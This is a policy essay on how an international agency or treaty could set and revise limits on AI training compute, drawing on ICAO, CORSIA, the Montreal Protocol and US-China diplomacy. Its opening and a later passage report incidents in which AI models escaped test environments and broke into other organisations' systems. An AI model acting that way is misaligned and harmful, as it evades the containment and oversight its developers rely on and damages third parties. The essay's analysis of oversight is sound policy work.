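On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks. The body would also keep a registry of serious incidents and eventually publish it, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı* (2026) adds that governments would create the body with experts in AI and cybersecurity, and that its standards would cover how to run models safely while they are connected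 to the internet. For now, the signatories want developers to keep such models off outside networks.

The letter followed several incidents in which AI models escaped weak test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign it and blames such incidents mainly on poor engineering. The signatories partly agree, calling some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports. A few days earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had said that existing law there was enough to deal with rogue AI.

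The incidents support the general case for a standing body, because each one can reveal a weakness that nobody had written a rule about. But the scientists' main proposals do not include a limit on compute, and a containment standard is easier to leave to experts than a growth rate. Engineers can test whether a model escapes a sealed environment, but they can't settle by testing whether compute should grow by 0.1 or 0.2 OOM a year, because the answer also depends on how much risk and delay people are willing to accept.

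### How ICAO makes a standard

Governments signed the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (ICAO, 2000), the treaty that created ICAO, in Chicago on 7 December 1944. Article 37 empowers ICAO to adopt and amend international standards on listed subjects, including pilots' licences, airworthiness and the rules of the air. It also covers other matters of safety, regularity and efficiency in air navigation, so ICAO can respond to problems that the treaty's drafters did not foresee. Panels of specialists prepare most standards, and member states comment on the drafts.

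The Council then votes under Article 90, where adoption takes two-thirds of its members, or 24 of the 36. The Council sends the new standard to all 193 member states, and it takes effect after three months, or a longer period that the Council chooses, unless a majority of states (at least 97) register their disapproval. A government that does nothing therefore lets the standard through, whereas its inaction would hold up an ordinary treaty amendment.

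Under the same procedure, 24 governments could tighten a compute limit within a few months. A government that disliked the new rate could stop it only if more than half the members objected.

That government would also have an easier way out. Under Article 38, a state that finds a standard impracticable to follow, or considers a different rule necessary, notifies ICAO of the difference. It has 60 days to do this when an existing standard is amended. The Council must pass the notice on to the other members but has no power to reject it.

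A state must follow an ICAO standard or give notice that it does not, so the standards are less binding than people often say. The duty to give notice has no exception, but the standard applies only to states that have not opted out. ICAO also publishes recommended practices, which create an even weaker expectation. A compute limit under these rules would therefore be compulsory only for governments willing to accept it.

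The high seas are the exception. Each state regulates flight over its own territory, but over the high seas "the rules in force shall be those established under this Convention", according to Article 12 as printed in Macau's Official Gazette. ICAO's Council adopts these rules by a two-thirds vote, and states cannot use Article 38 to depart from them there. The Council can therefore make law for aircraft over more than half of the earth's surface.

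This is an example of states giving an international body the power to legislate, but they gave up little in doing so, because none owned the airspace over the oceans and all wanted to prevent collisions there. Data centres stand on national territory, where the same governments insisted on keeping an opt-out.

### What gives the standards force

Most states follow most of ICAO's standards anyway, because their airlines need to fly abroad. Under Article 33, members only have to recognise one another's airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. A state that opts out of a standard and sets lower requirements does not break the treaty, but it can lose access to foreign airports. Trager and colleagues point out that China's aviation law contains the same condition for foreign flight crews.

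Governments also need to know whether a state applies the standards it claims to follow. Since 1999, ICAO has audited member states' safety oversight under a universal programme, and it publishes how well each state complies. The auditors examine areas such as aviation law, licensing and how the authorities resolve safety problems. They can identify a "Significant Safety Concern", a warning that a state may be unable to supervise its airlines or airports properly. ICAO often helps states after an audit. After its 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, for example, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there.

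ICAO cannot ground an airline, so the penalties come from national and regional regulators. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether other countries supervise their airlines to ICAO's standards. It downgraded Mexico in 2021. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until the FAA restored Mexico's rating in 2023. The European Union publishes a list of airlines that may not fly there. It banned every Indonesian airline in 2007 and removed the last of them from the list in 2018. Trager and colleagues write that shipping works in much the same way. The International Maritime Organization audits states but has no enforcement powers, while ports can detain or turn away ships from states that fall short.

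These penalties work best against states that need access to a larger market. The United States has filed many differences, and foreign regulators have not shut out its airlines because of them. Those regulators can still refuse to rely on American safety decisions when the danger is plain. In March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, China and the European Union grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified, shortly before the FAA grounded it too. A training run above a compute limit might cause no visible harm at first, and governments would have to confront a powerful state over a risk that its leaders denied.

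States also might not create an ICAO today. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) treats it as a model for setting global AI standards, but notes that formal treaty commitments were more likely to succeed at the end of the Second World War, when governments founded it. Today, many formal and informal organisations share the work. Trager and colleagues think their scheme could work without a treaty granting the organisation legal powers, because members' own trade laws would create the pressure to comply. A small group of states could start it and admit others later, but for a growth limit, that first group would need to include the states where companies carry out the largest runs.

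### CORSIA, a limit on growth

The Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA) is closer to a compute growth allowance than most of ICAO's standards, which describe how to do something safely. It sets a baseline for carbon dioxide emissions and applies to growth above it. ICAO's Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, agreed on the scheme in October 2016. Airlines may exceed the baseline, but they must offset the excess by buying credits from projects that reduce emissions elsewhere. Because CORSIA charges for growth instead of forbidding it, states found it easier to accept than a cap would have been.

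Each year ICAO calculates what share of the emissions covered by the scheme is above the baseline, and every airline has to offset that share of its own emissions. If the baseline is 100 million tonnes and emissions reach 120 million, the share is one-sixth, and an airline that emitted 6 million tonnes has to offset 1 million. If the baseline were 85 million, the same airline would have to offset 1.75 million. A 15% cut in the baseline thus raises the amount the airline has to offset by 75%, so airlines and governments have a strong interest in where the baseline is set.

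The original baseline was the average of emissions in 2019 and 2020. The pandemic roughly halved international aviation's emissions, which would have lowered the average to about three-quarters of the 2019 level. Airlines would have had to offset far more once traffic recovered, and they asked for relief. In June 2020 the Council decided to use 2019 alone for the first three years. Emissions stayed below that level through 2023, so airlines had nothing to offset. In October 2022 the Assembly set the baseline for 2024 to 2035 at 85% of 2019 emissions, which was stricter than the temporary baseline but looser than the original formula would have been.

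Supporters of a rule-setting agency can point out that ICAO corrected the baseline within months of an unforeseen shock, whereas a treaty amendment would have taken years. But the correction also shows how much influence airlines have when a standing body reconsiders a limit. They had a reasonable case, since nobody had meant to base the scheme on a year when most aircraft were grounded, but they still ended up with a looser limit than states had agreed in 2016. If a compute agency could revise its baseline as easily, AI companies and their governments would have a strong incentive to press for an increase after each setback.

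Participation was voluntary in the pilot phase (2021 to 2023) and remains voluntary in the first phase (2024 to 2026). The number of participating states has risen from 88 in 2021 to about 130 in 2026, but China, India, Russia and Brazil have stayed out. From 2027 the scheme is supposed to cover every state that had a substantial share of international air traffic in 2018. The least developed countries, small island states and landlocked developing countries are exempt unless they volunteer.

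Offsetting applies only to flights between two participating states. If a government stays out, all airlines, domestic and foreign, are exempt on routes to and from its territory, so its refusal gives its own airlines no advantage over their competitors on those routes. This design made it much easier for some states to join before others, although it leaves many flights uncovered.

Several governments formally objected to the Assembly's resolutions on CORSIA. China and India argued that developing countries, whose airlines were growing fastest, would carry too much of the burden. Russia also entered a reservation. European states had the opposite worry and reserved the right to apply their own carbon market to airlines, whatever ICAO decided. These reservations record disagreement with resolutions that are not binding in any case. The Council adopted the detailed rules as standards in 2018,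 and Article 38 allows a state to file a difference to those too.

In late 2026, CORSIA is therefore established, but its hardest test is still to come. Airlines have obligations for 2024 to 2026 but do not have to hand over the credits until January 2028. The large states that stayed out are due to join in 2027, but it is unclear whether all of them will apply the rules, and ICAO cannot force them to. The European Union has kept some pressure on the scheme through a law that required the European Commission to assess CORSIA by July 2026 and, if it fell short, to propose extending the EU's own carbon market to flights leaving Europe.

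### If a leading state opts out

An opt-out does more damage to a compute cap than to most aviation standards. If one country uses unusual runway markings, pilots can learn them, and flying elsewhere remains as safe. If one leading country opts out of a compute limit, its companies can build the systems that the limit was meant to delay. If their largest runs kept growing by 0.5 OOM a year while everyone else's grew by 0.2, after five years they would be about 32 times the size allowed elsewhere. Long before then, rival governments would have strong reasons to file their own opt-out notices.

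CORSIA's route rule cannot easily solve this problem, because an airline escapes the scheme only on certain routes, while a company can sell an AI system trained in one country almost anywhere. The import ban in Trager and colleagues' proposal would come closest to the same effect, because participating states would bar products that relied on the forbidden system. But the ban would not stop the government or armed forces of the country that trained the system from using it, and customs officers would struggle to tell which AI had helped to design a product.

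Supporters of a rule-setting agency can reply that members should make access to chips depend on compliance. A state could still formally opt out, but the agency would then treat it as uncertified, and the other states would stop selling it advanced chips. Belfield argues that this pressure would last, because chips improve so quickly that a stockpile is soon out of date. A company that cannot buy new ones falls behind its competitors.

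The argument is weaker when a cap holds those competitors back. A state that has opted out can overtake them without the newest chips if it has enough chips to exceed the limit. Belfield discusses a possible remedy in which a chip would need regular signed approval to keep working normally, similar to the hardware keys that Finke mentions. This could restrict chips a state had already bought, but only if the manufacturers had built in the mechanism and the state could not remove it.

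Chip access would also affect states very unequally. Belfield mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might resent the conditions, but they would find it hard to do without foreign supplies. China is a more difficult case. He thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to existing export controls and fears of espionage. He does see a benefit for China in his scheme, since it could regain access to advanced chips if it accepted verification. The offer would be less attractive if China expected to make good enough chips itself, but in 2024 he thought that was years or decades away.

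If the United States opted out, the other members would have to restrict chip access for the country that leads the existing controls. They would have some leverage, because American companies depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands. But Taiwan and the Netherlands rely on the United States for much of their security, and cutting off American companies would deprive their own manufacturers of their largest customers.

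## The case for dividing the power between states and agency

ICAO's members let its Council write standards partly because they can opt out of them, but opt-outs by leading states would ruin a compute limit. A divided mandate instead tries to win states' consent with a treaty that fixes a formula for the limit and a range for its yearly rate. Member states revise the rate within that range by a fast procedure that binds all of them, while the agency advises them and inspects. Governments lose the right to refuse a particular revision, but parliaments know the strictest and loosest limits the treaty allows when they ratify it.

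The main argument for this division is that experts can estimate how much compute a new training method saves, while the choice of a growth rate is political. There is also a practical reason to leave the choice to states. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a system where AI chips carry built-in controls and an international body limits the size of clusters of chips without them. The body would follow the technology and might tighten or relax the limits. But nothing could stop a country that makes its own chips from leaving the controls out, so the paper concludes that countries would have to renegotiate the thresholds continuously.

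### Who would change the number

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would impose a halt, possibly for decades, rather than a growth allowance, and would ban research that makes training more efficient. Its procedure for changing the limit could still be used for a growth allowance.

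The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs need no approval. Further training of existing models has a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP. Nobody can recall models already released to the public, but the drafters think states can still prevent large modifications to them.

A technical body under a Director-General would test new models and propose changes to these thresholds. An Executive Council would sit above it, with the United States and China as the only members at first. The Council would act by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

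The draft is less clear about ordinary changes. One article has the technical body propose them, while another lets the body make them itself, subject to a veto. If the two governments did nothing, a proposal that needed approval would fail, but a change subject to a veto would stand.

The articles on thresholds and revision set no numerical bounds, so the United States and China could, if they agreed, lower the main threshold to 10²³ FLOP or raise it to 10²⁷, and every other member would have to follow. They could also amend the treaty. Other states could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote unless the Council admitted them. Scher and colleagues argue that a small Council can respond quickly and that the two leading AI powers would dominate any agreement anyway. For every other member, however, two foreign governments would be setting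 the rules. A member that objected to a change could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would have to disable its large clusters of AI chips or hand them over.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) starts from a much higher limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, which was above any training run at the time. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* would not permit a run of that size until 2037. Aguirre would also limit how fast a finished system may run. The United States would act first, then negotiate an agreement with China and other countries that can make advanced chips. This agreement would create an agency modelled on the IAEA. The agency and the signatories would agree on limits, which would have legal force in the signatory countries.

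In Aguirre's proposal, the agency could later lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if there were strong guarantees of safety. He does not mention the signatories' role in these changes, so an agency that began by sharing power with states could end up setting the rules itself. But elsewhere in the essay he would prohibit larger systems until there is international agreement to lift the cap, which suggests that states would still have to consent. The essay includes no voting rule and no bounds on the agency's power, so negotiators would have to settle how much it had.

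Finke recommends a five-year treaty. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening the limit. These conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would have to agree to them. If unanimity seemed unlikely, the treaty could let a designated group of parties decide for the rest.

Deadlock would have different effects under these proposals. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the existing limit stays in place, so a government that wants a looser limit has to persuade its rival. Under Finke's proposal, the treaty ends after five years unless the parties accept the conditions or agree to a two-year extension, so the same government may only have to wait for the treaty to end. Finke warns that developers who expect a fixed-term limit to expire could use the time to prepare for a surge. A growth allowance lies between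 these two, because its formula keeps raising the limit at a known rate during a deadlock.

### Changing the rate

States have accepted binding votes on numerical limits before. The original text of the 1987 *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* scheduled a cut in consumption of the main group of these substances to half the 1986 level. The cut would apply unless two-thirds of the parties present and voting, representing at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. A deadlock would therefore have left the stricter limit in force.

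Under Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol*, the parties can adjust the limits without a new treaty. Expert panels first assess the science, the available technology and the costs. The secretariat sends out any proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties then try to reach consensus and can use a two-thirds vote only as a last resort. They have adopted every adjustment by consensus.

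*Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the treaty's rule that an adjustment is "binding on all Parties". An adjustment normally takes effect six months after the United Nations notifies the parties. No parliament has to ratify it and no party can opt out, although an American court has held that some other decisions of the parties were not law in the United States.

The *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* changed a percentage in the treaty's limit on HCFCs, a group of chemicals that replaced more damaging ones, from 3.1 to 2.8. The parties adopted this change on 7 December 1995, and it took effect for all of them on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Members of a compute treaty could use the same method to change a yearly rate from 0.2 OOM to 0.18, which would take about eight months.

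As the science improves, the parties can also use this procedure to adjust the weights they use to add up different chemicals. Each chemical's weight, called its "ozone-depleting potential", reflects how much damage a tonne of it does. A treaty that limited effective compute could include a similar table of efficiency factors for training methods. Agreeing on these factors would be harder because training methods, unlike ozone chemistry, are often trade secrets.

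Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* shows that the parties' 1992 meeting in Copenhagen adopted an amendment as well as adjustments that bound every party. A 2016 amendment added HFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases. It entered into force in 2019, but the United States did not ratify it until 2022. A compute treaty could similarly let a vote change the growth rate for training runs but require each state's consent to a new limit on the compute that finished models use.

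Governments accepted binding adjustments partly because they had already agreed to limit the chemicals, so a vote could change only the amount and the timing. Manufacturers expected to sell substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. It gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, financial help.

The voting rule offered further protection. At first, an adjustment needed a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the parties' total consumption, so the largest consumers could block a change if they acted together. An amendment published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced this condition with separate majorities among developing countries and among all other parties, so that neither group could outvote the other.

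A compute treaty could copy the Montreal Protocol's narrow scope, voting protections and trade restrictions, but it would have no good equivalent for the substitute chemicals. A refrigerator manufacturer could switch to another chemical and sell much the same product. An AI developer that reached the compute limit could look for better algorithms, but these would either count against a limit on effective compute or undermine a limit that counted only operations. AI also offers countries the prospect of a military lead over their rivals, which ozone-depleting chemicals did not.

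### Changing the counting rule

A compute treaty also needs a way to correct its counting rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for purely administrative or technical changes to its annexes. The head of the OPCW, which oversees the convention, has 60 days to evaluate a proposal, according to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 governments, then has 90 days to make a recommendation.

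Under *CWC treaty article 15*, a change that the Council recommends passes unless a member state objects within another 90 days. A single objection sends the proposal to a conference of all members, which can adopt it by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days later. Even without an objection, the process can take about fourteen months.

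In November 2019 the conference of member states added several groups of chemicals to the convention's list of the most dangerous agents, including Novichok agents, a type of nerve agent that attackers had used in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. The conference adopted the additions by consensus rather than treating states' silence as approval, and they took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack.

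States could accept this procedure because listing a chemical mainly changes what they must declare and let inspectors check. The convention already bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. The added chemicals also had almost no commercial use, so few companies had a reason to lobby against them. Scher and colleagues cite the convention's distinction between amendments and technical changes and suggest their proposed treaty could adopt similar language.

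For compute, the procedure would suit small corrections, such as how to convert operations at different numerical precisions into one unit. Larger changes to the counting rule could alter the limit as much as a vote on the rate. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a small model on answers from a larger model that took 10²⁷ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues' definition of a training run covers only computation that adjusts a model's own parameters, so the small model would count as 10²⁶ FLOP. Aguirre also counts the larger model's training, for a total of at least 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That difference equals five years of growth at 0.2 OOM a year, and governments would be unlikely to treat it as a technical correction.

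### Letting states propose their own limits

Under the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, each government estimates how much morphine and other controlled drugs its country will need for medicine and science the following year. The International Narcotics Control Board, thirteen experts who serve in a personal capacity, examines the estimates and may ask for an explanation. It can amend an estimate only with the government's consent, but if they disagree, it can publish its own. If a government submits nothing, the Board sets an estimate for it.

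The estimates then limit the total a country may manufacture and import, after adjustments for exports and stocks. If shipments take a country over its limit, the Board can notify the other members, which must then stop exporting to it except in special cases, such as an urgent medical need. A government that runs short can submit a supplementary estimate during the year, explaining why it needs more.

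States found this system acceptable because they propose the figures themselves, and few governments want more opiates than their hospitals can use. Medical demand also gives the Board a basis for questioning an estimate, which it can compare with past consumption. Compute has no comparable measure of need, so a government could justify almost any amount by pointing to its rivals' plans. A national total also wouldn't limit the size of a single training run, because a country could stay within its total and still use most of its chips to train one model.

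The method would work better for chips than for the growth rate. Governments could declare the advanced chips they planned to buy each year, and the agency could publish its own figure if it thought a declaration was too high. Exporting countries would stop deliveries once a buyer reached its total.

### Delegating a threshold

European Union states have already delegated the power to revise a threshold for training compute. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer then has extra duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks, but can argue that the presumption is wrong.

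The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, have three months to object and can extend the deadline by another three. Either can block the change or withdraw the Commission's power to make it. The Commission does not have to wait for Parliament's full approval, so *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives this procedure as an example of the fast revision that any compute threshold would need.

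But a body that can revise a figure may not do so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the Act has no formula for automatic adjustment, although the compute behind frontier models has doubled about every six months. Until the Commission acts, the threshold stays the same and applies to more and more models. The paper refers to a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically. A growth allowance would need fewer such decisions.

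The delegation was easier to accept because the threshold only triggers duties. A developer can exceed it and still release its model, whereas a compute limit would forbid the training run. EU members had also given law-making powers to common institutions long before the AI Act, and a court can enforce the limits on those powers. A global compute treaty would have no such institutions. It could still adopt the right to object, for instance by letting an agency's proposal take effect unless a specified number of governments opposed it within three months. This would speed up revision but also shift the agency's mandate towards rule-setting.

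### An illustrative clause

The following clause combines several of these procedures. It is an illustration, and no government or organisation has proposed it.

> **Article 5: Annual allowance (illustration)**
>
> 1. No party shall permit a training run larger than the limit for the year in which the run begins. The limit for 2028 is 10²⁷ FLOP. The limit for each later year is the previous year's limit multiplied by 10^r.
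>
> 2. The rate r is 0.2. The parties may change it under paragraph 4 to any value from 0.1 to 0.3.
>
> 3. Each year the agency shall report on hardware, training methods and risks, and shall recommend a rate. The agency has no vote.
>
> 4. The parties shall seek consensus on any change. If they fail, two-thirds of the parties present and voting may adopt it if they include every party that hosts more than one-tenth of the AI computing capacity declared to the agency.
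>
> 5. A new rate binds all parties from the first 1 January at least six months after its adoption, and remains in force until the parties change it. No party may opt out.
>
> 6. A technical change to the counting rule takes effect if no party objects within 90 days. If a party objects, or if the change would alter the permitted size of any run by more than one-tenth, paragraph 4 applies.
>
> 7. Only an amendment that the parties ratify may change the limit for 2028, the bounds in paragraph 2 or the voting rule.

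If nobody changes the rate, the limit reaches 10²⁸ FLOP in 2033. If the parties lower the rate to 0.1 from 2031, the 2033 limit is about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and if they raise it to 0.3, about 2 × 10²⁸. The strictest and loosest choices differ by a factor of four three years after a vote. Over ten years, the limit must rise by a factor of between 10 and 1,000.

The floor assures governments and companies that a vote cannot turn a slowdown into a halt, and the ceiling assures cautious states that a vote cannot permit rapid growth. Scher and colleagues would presumably reject the floor, because they do not think any growth is safe under present conditions. The agency's yearly report could include results from tests of existing models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues that such tests cannot serve as the main limit, because they may miss unknown dangers, but can help regulators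 calibrate a compute threshold.

The voting rule would probably be the hardest part to negotiate. Suppose the United States hosted 60% of declared capacity and China 15%. If a majority had to represent at least half of all capacity, as the Montreal Protocol originally required for consumption, the United States could block any change alone. China would be unlikely to accept this rule, because the other parties would hold 85% of capacity and could pass changes without it. Paragraph 4 gives both countries a veto. It would also give one to any other country that passed one-tenth of capacity, so an ambitious government would have a reason to build more data centres.

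If Washington and Beijing each had a veto, the rate would change only when neither objected enough to use it. The rate might stay at 0.2 for years, even if the agency repeatedly reported that this was too fast. The starting rate could therefore matter more than the procedure for changing it, and negotiators would have to choose a starting rate that most members could tolerate indefinitely.

The floor would also prevent the parties from freezing the limit after a serious accident. To allow a temporary freeze, they could add a version of Scher and colleagues' emergency power, under which the head of the agency could hold new training runs to the previous year's limit for thirty days. This would give the two governments time to examine the evidence, and the agency could not make the order permanent without their approval. But at a rate of 0.2, the order would reduce the largest permitted run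 by only about 37%. If the accident showed that models well below the limit were dangerous, the agency would need the power to stop training runs altogether, which states might be much less willing to grant.

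## The case that the leading states will grant neither power

A limit on compute growth would mostly restrict companies in the United States and China, so an agency would need the consent of both governments whether it inspected or made the rules. Critics give technical reasons why no agency could do the job and political reasons why the two governments would refuse to create one.

### AI compared with nuclear material

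In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published by the London think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue on technical grounds that verification on the IAEA's model would not work for AI. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These are hard to obtain, and a routine inspection can uncover secret work from even a tiny trace of them. AI, by contrast, is mostly software with uses throughout the economy, and models that anyone can download make it even harder to contain.

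Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because verification is practically impossible. He said developers may keep their most advanced work secret, huge numbers of people use what they build, and the same technology often serves both civilians and armed forces. He added that much depends on the Pentagon, which knows how hard AI is to control.

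These arguments are strongest against an agency that tries to control how people use AI. A growth limit applies earlier, during training, when a developer still needs thousands of chips. Afina and Lewis accept that training can take supercomputers and heavy investment. Inspectors could count the chips without tracking every copy of the finished model. Kozyulin's point about secrecy is harder to answer, because a large training run in a military data centre would be as dangerous as one in a company's, but armed forces would probably resist foreign inspectors.

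Afina and Lewis also doubt that governments have a strong enough motive. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and the fear of nuclear war led states to create the IAEA and the NPT. In June 2023, by contrast, Afina and Lewis saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk. The incidents of 2026, in which AI models broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems, have weakened this objection by showing that developers can lose control of their models. But none of the incidents did damage comparable to a nuclear attack.

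Afina and Lewis reject inspections like the IAEA's, but one of the alternatives they prefer involves more international rule-making. That alternative is an agency like the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), whose members meet every three or four years to revise the Radio Regulations, a binding treaty on the use of radio frequencies. Another is a scientific body inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research and makes no rules.

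### Several bodies instead of one

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, in Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), expect AI to come under a "regime complex", overlapping institutions with none in charge of the others. One institution might assess the science while others agree on standards or help poorer countries use AI. Small groups of countries could handle questions the whole world cannot agree on. Klein and Patrick think binding treaties will be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term, so governments will have to start with declarations and voluntary norms.

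They also acknowledge the drawback that a country that dislikes one institution can turn to another or found a rival, which they consider especially common between adversaries such as the United States and China. China has already proposed its own institution. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, called for a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai.

Rival institutions would be especially harmful to a growth limit. If one group of states let training runs grow by 0.2 OOM a year and another allowed 0.4, the second group's limit would be ten times as high after five years, and companies would have a reason to move their largest runs there. Separate bodies could still do the research and the inspections, as long as every country able to exceed the limit accepted the same one. Klein and Patrick's example is consistent with this, because the institutions they list for climate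 change include the Montreal Protocol, which sets binding numerical limits.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objects that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants the European Union and the United States to enforce existing European legislation and laws against computer attacks, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. Governments could start at once, but these laws do not limit how fast training runs may grow.

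### What Washington and Beijing want

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. President Trump answered the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). A day later he called the fear that AI would take over the world a "hoax" (Mint, *AI development pace debate grows*). Before meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, later that month, he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" (DNA India, *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI*).

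Trump's language did not soften in the autumn. VOA reported in late November that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He also said it had "some bad elements" and "we have to watch it", so he accepts some caution. But his position rules out an agency that writes a limit, and under it an agency that only inspects would have no limit to check.

A country that believes it is winning has a good reason to refuse a shared limit. After the September summit, Trump put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Suppose a one-year lead means the largest American training run is 0.5 OOM larger than the largest Chinese one, or about three times the size. If American runs then had to keep to a limit rising by 0.2 OOM a year while Chinese runs kept growing by 0.5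 OOM a year, China would catch up in 20 months. A lead of a year and a half would last 30 months. The United States might keep an advantage in methods or in the number of chips, but it would no longer have the largest runs.

By the same reasoning, China should welcome a shared limit, provided it could buy or make enough chips to reach it. Amodei did not offer that bargain in his essay, because he wanted both a slowdown and continued US restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China. When a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry about this on 14 September, its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied, "Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance". The ministry also called for "open and inclusive" development, NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports.

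Guo did not clearly reject any slowdown, although news reports presented his answer that way. The question combined calls to slow down with the claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the world, and he did not say whether China would accept a limit that applied equally to both countries. The state newspaper Global Times was blunter, accusing Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". As Mint notes, senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not asked for a slowdown either, and the government treats AI as a source of economic growth and global power.

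Chinese officials do take some of the dangers seriously. China's internet regulator has issued an updated safety framework that warns of larger and more sophisticated cyberattacks and of AI that develops beyond human control. Castillo and Chan report that the minister of state security has called for faster work on a system to manage AI risks. Neither step commits China to foreign inspections, but together they suggest that Beijing objects more to American control of the rules than to having rules.

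### What the two governments have agreed

At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to exchange views regularly on risks and benefits. The White House's summary calls this exchange the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI (quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed both arrangements (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Some people have nonetheless compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

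In a speech on 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He said one purpose of the dialogue was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences. He proposed no limit on development and no role for an international agency.

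When Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of closer cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough.

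Bessent later said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). VOA notes that this agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. An inspector could not check an unwritten agreement, and either government could later give its own version of what the presidents meant.

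Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China objected and threatened countermeasures. The United States was trying to slow China's AI while refusing to slow its own. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that an international limit would serve the same purpose, especially if an agency dominated by American allies set it.

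### What other governments and companies have signed

The clearest support for an international institution comes from governments that host few of the largest training runs. The Call for Control of September 2026 asks UN members to explore creating one. The list of signatories that Finland's president published on 21 September covers 20 countries and the European Commission. It has 22 names because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) put the number of countries at 21 in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, perhaps because she counted Finland twice. France and Britain were not among the first signatories, although the Call remained open to them.

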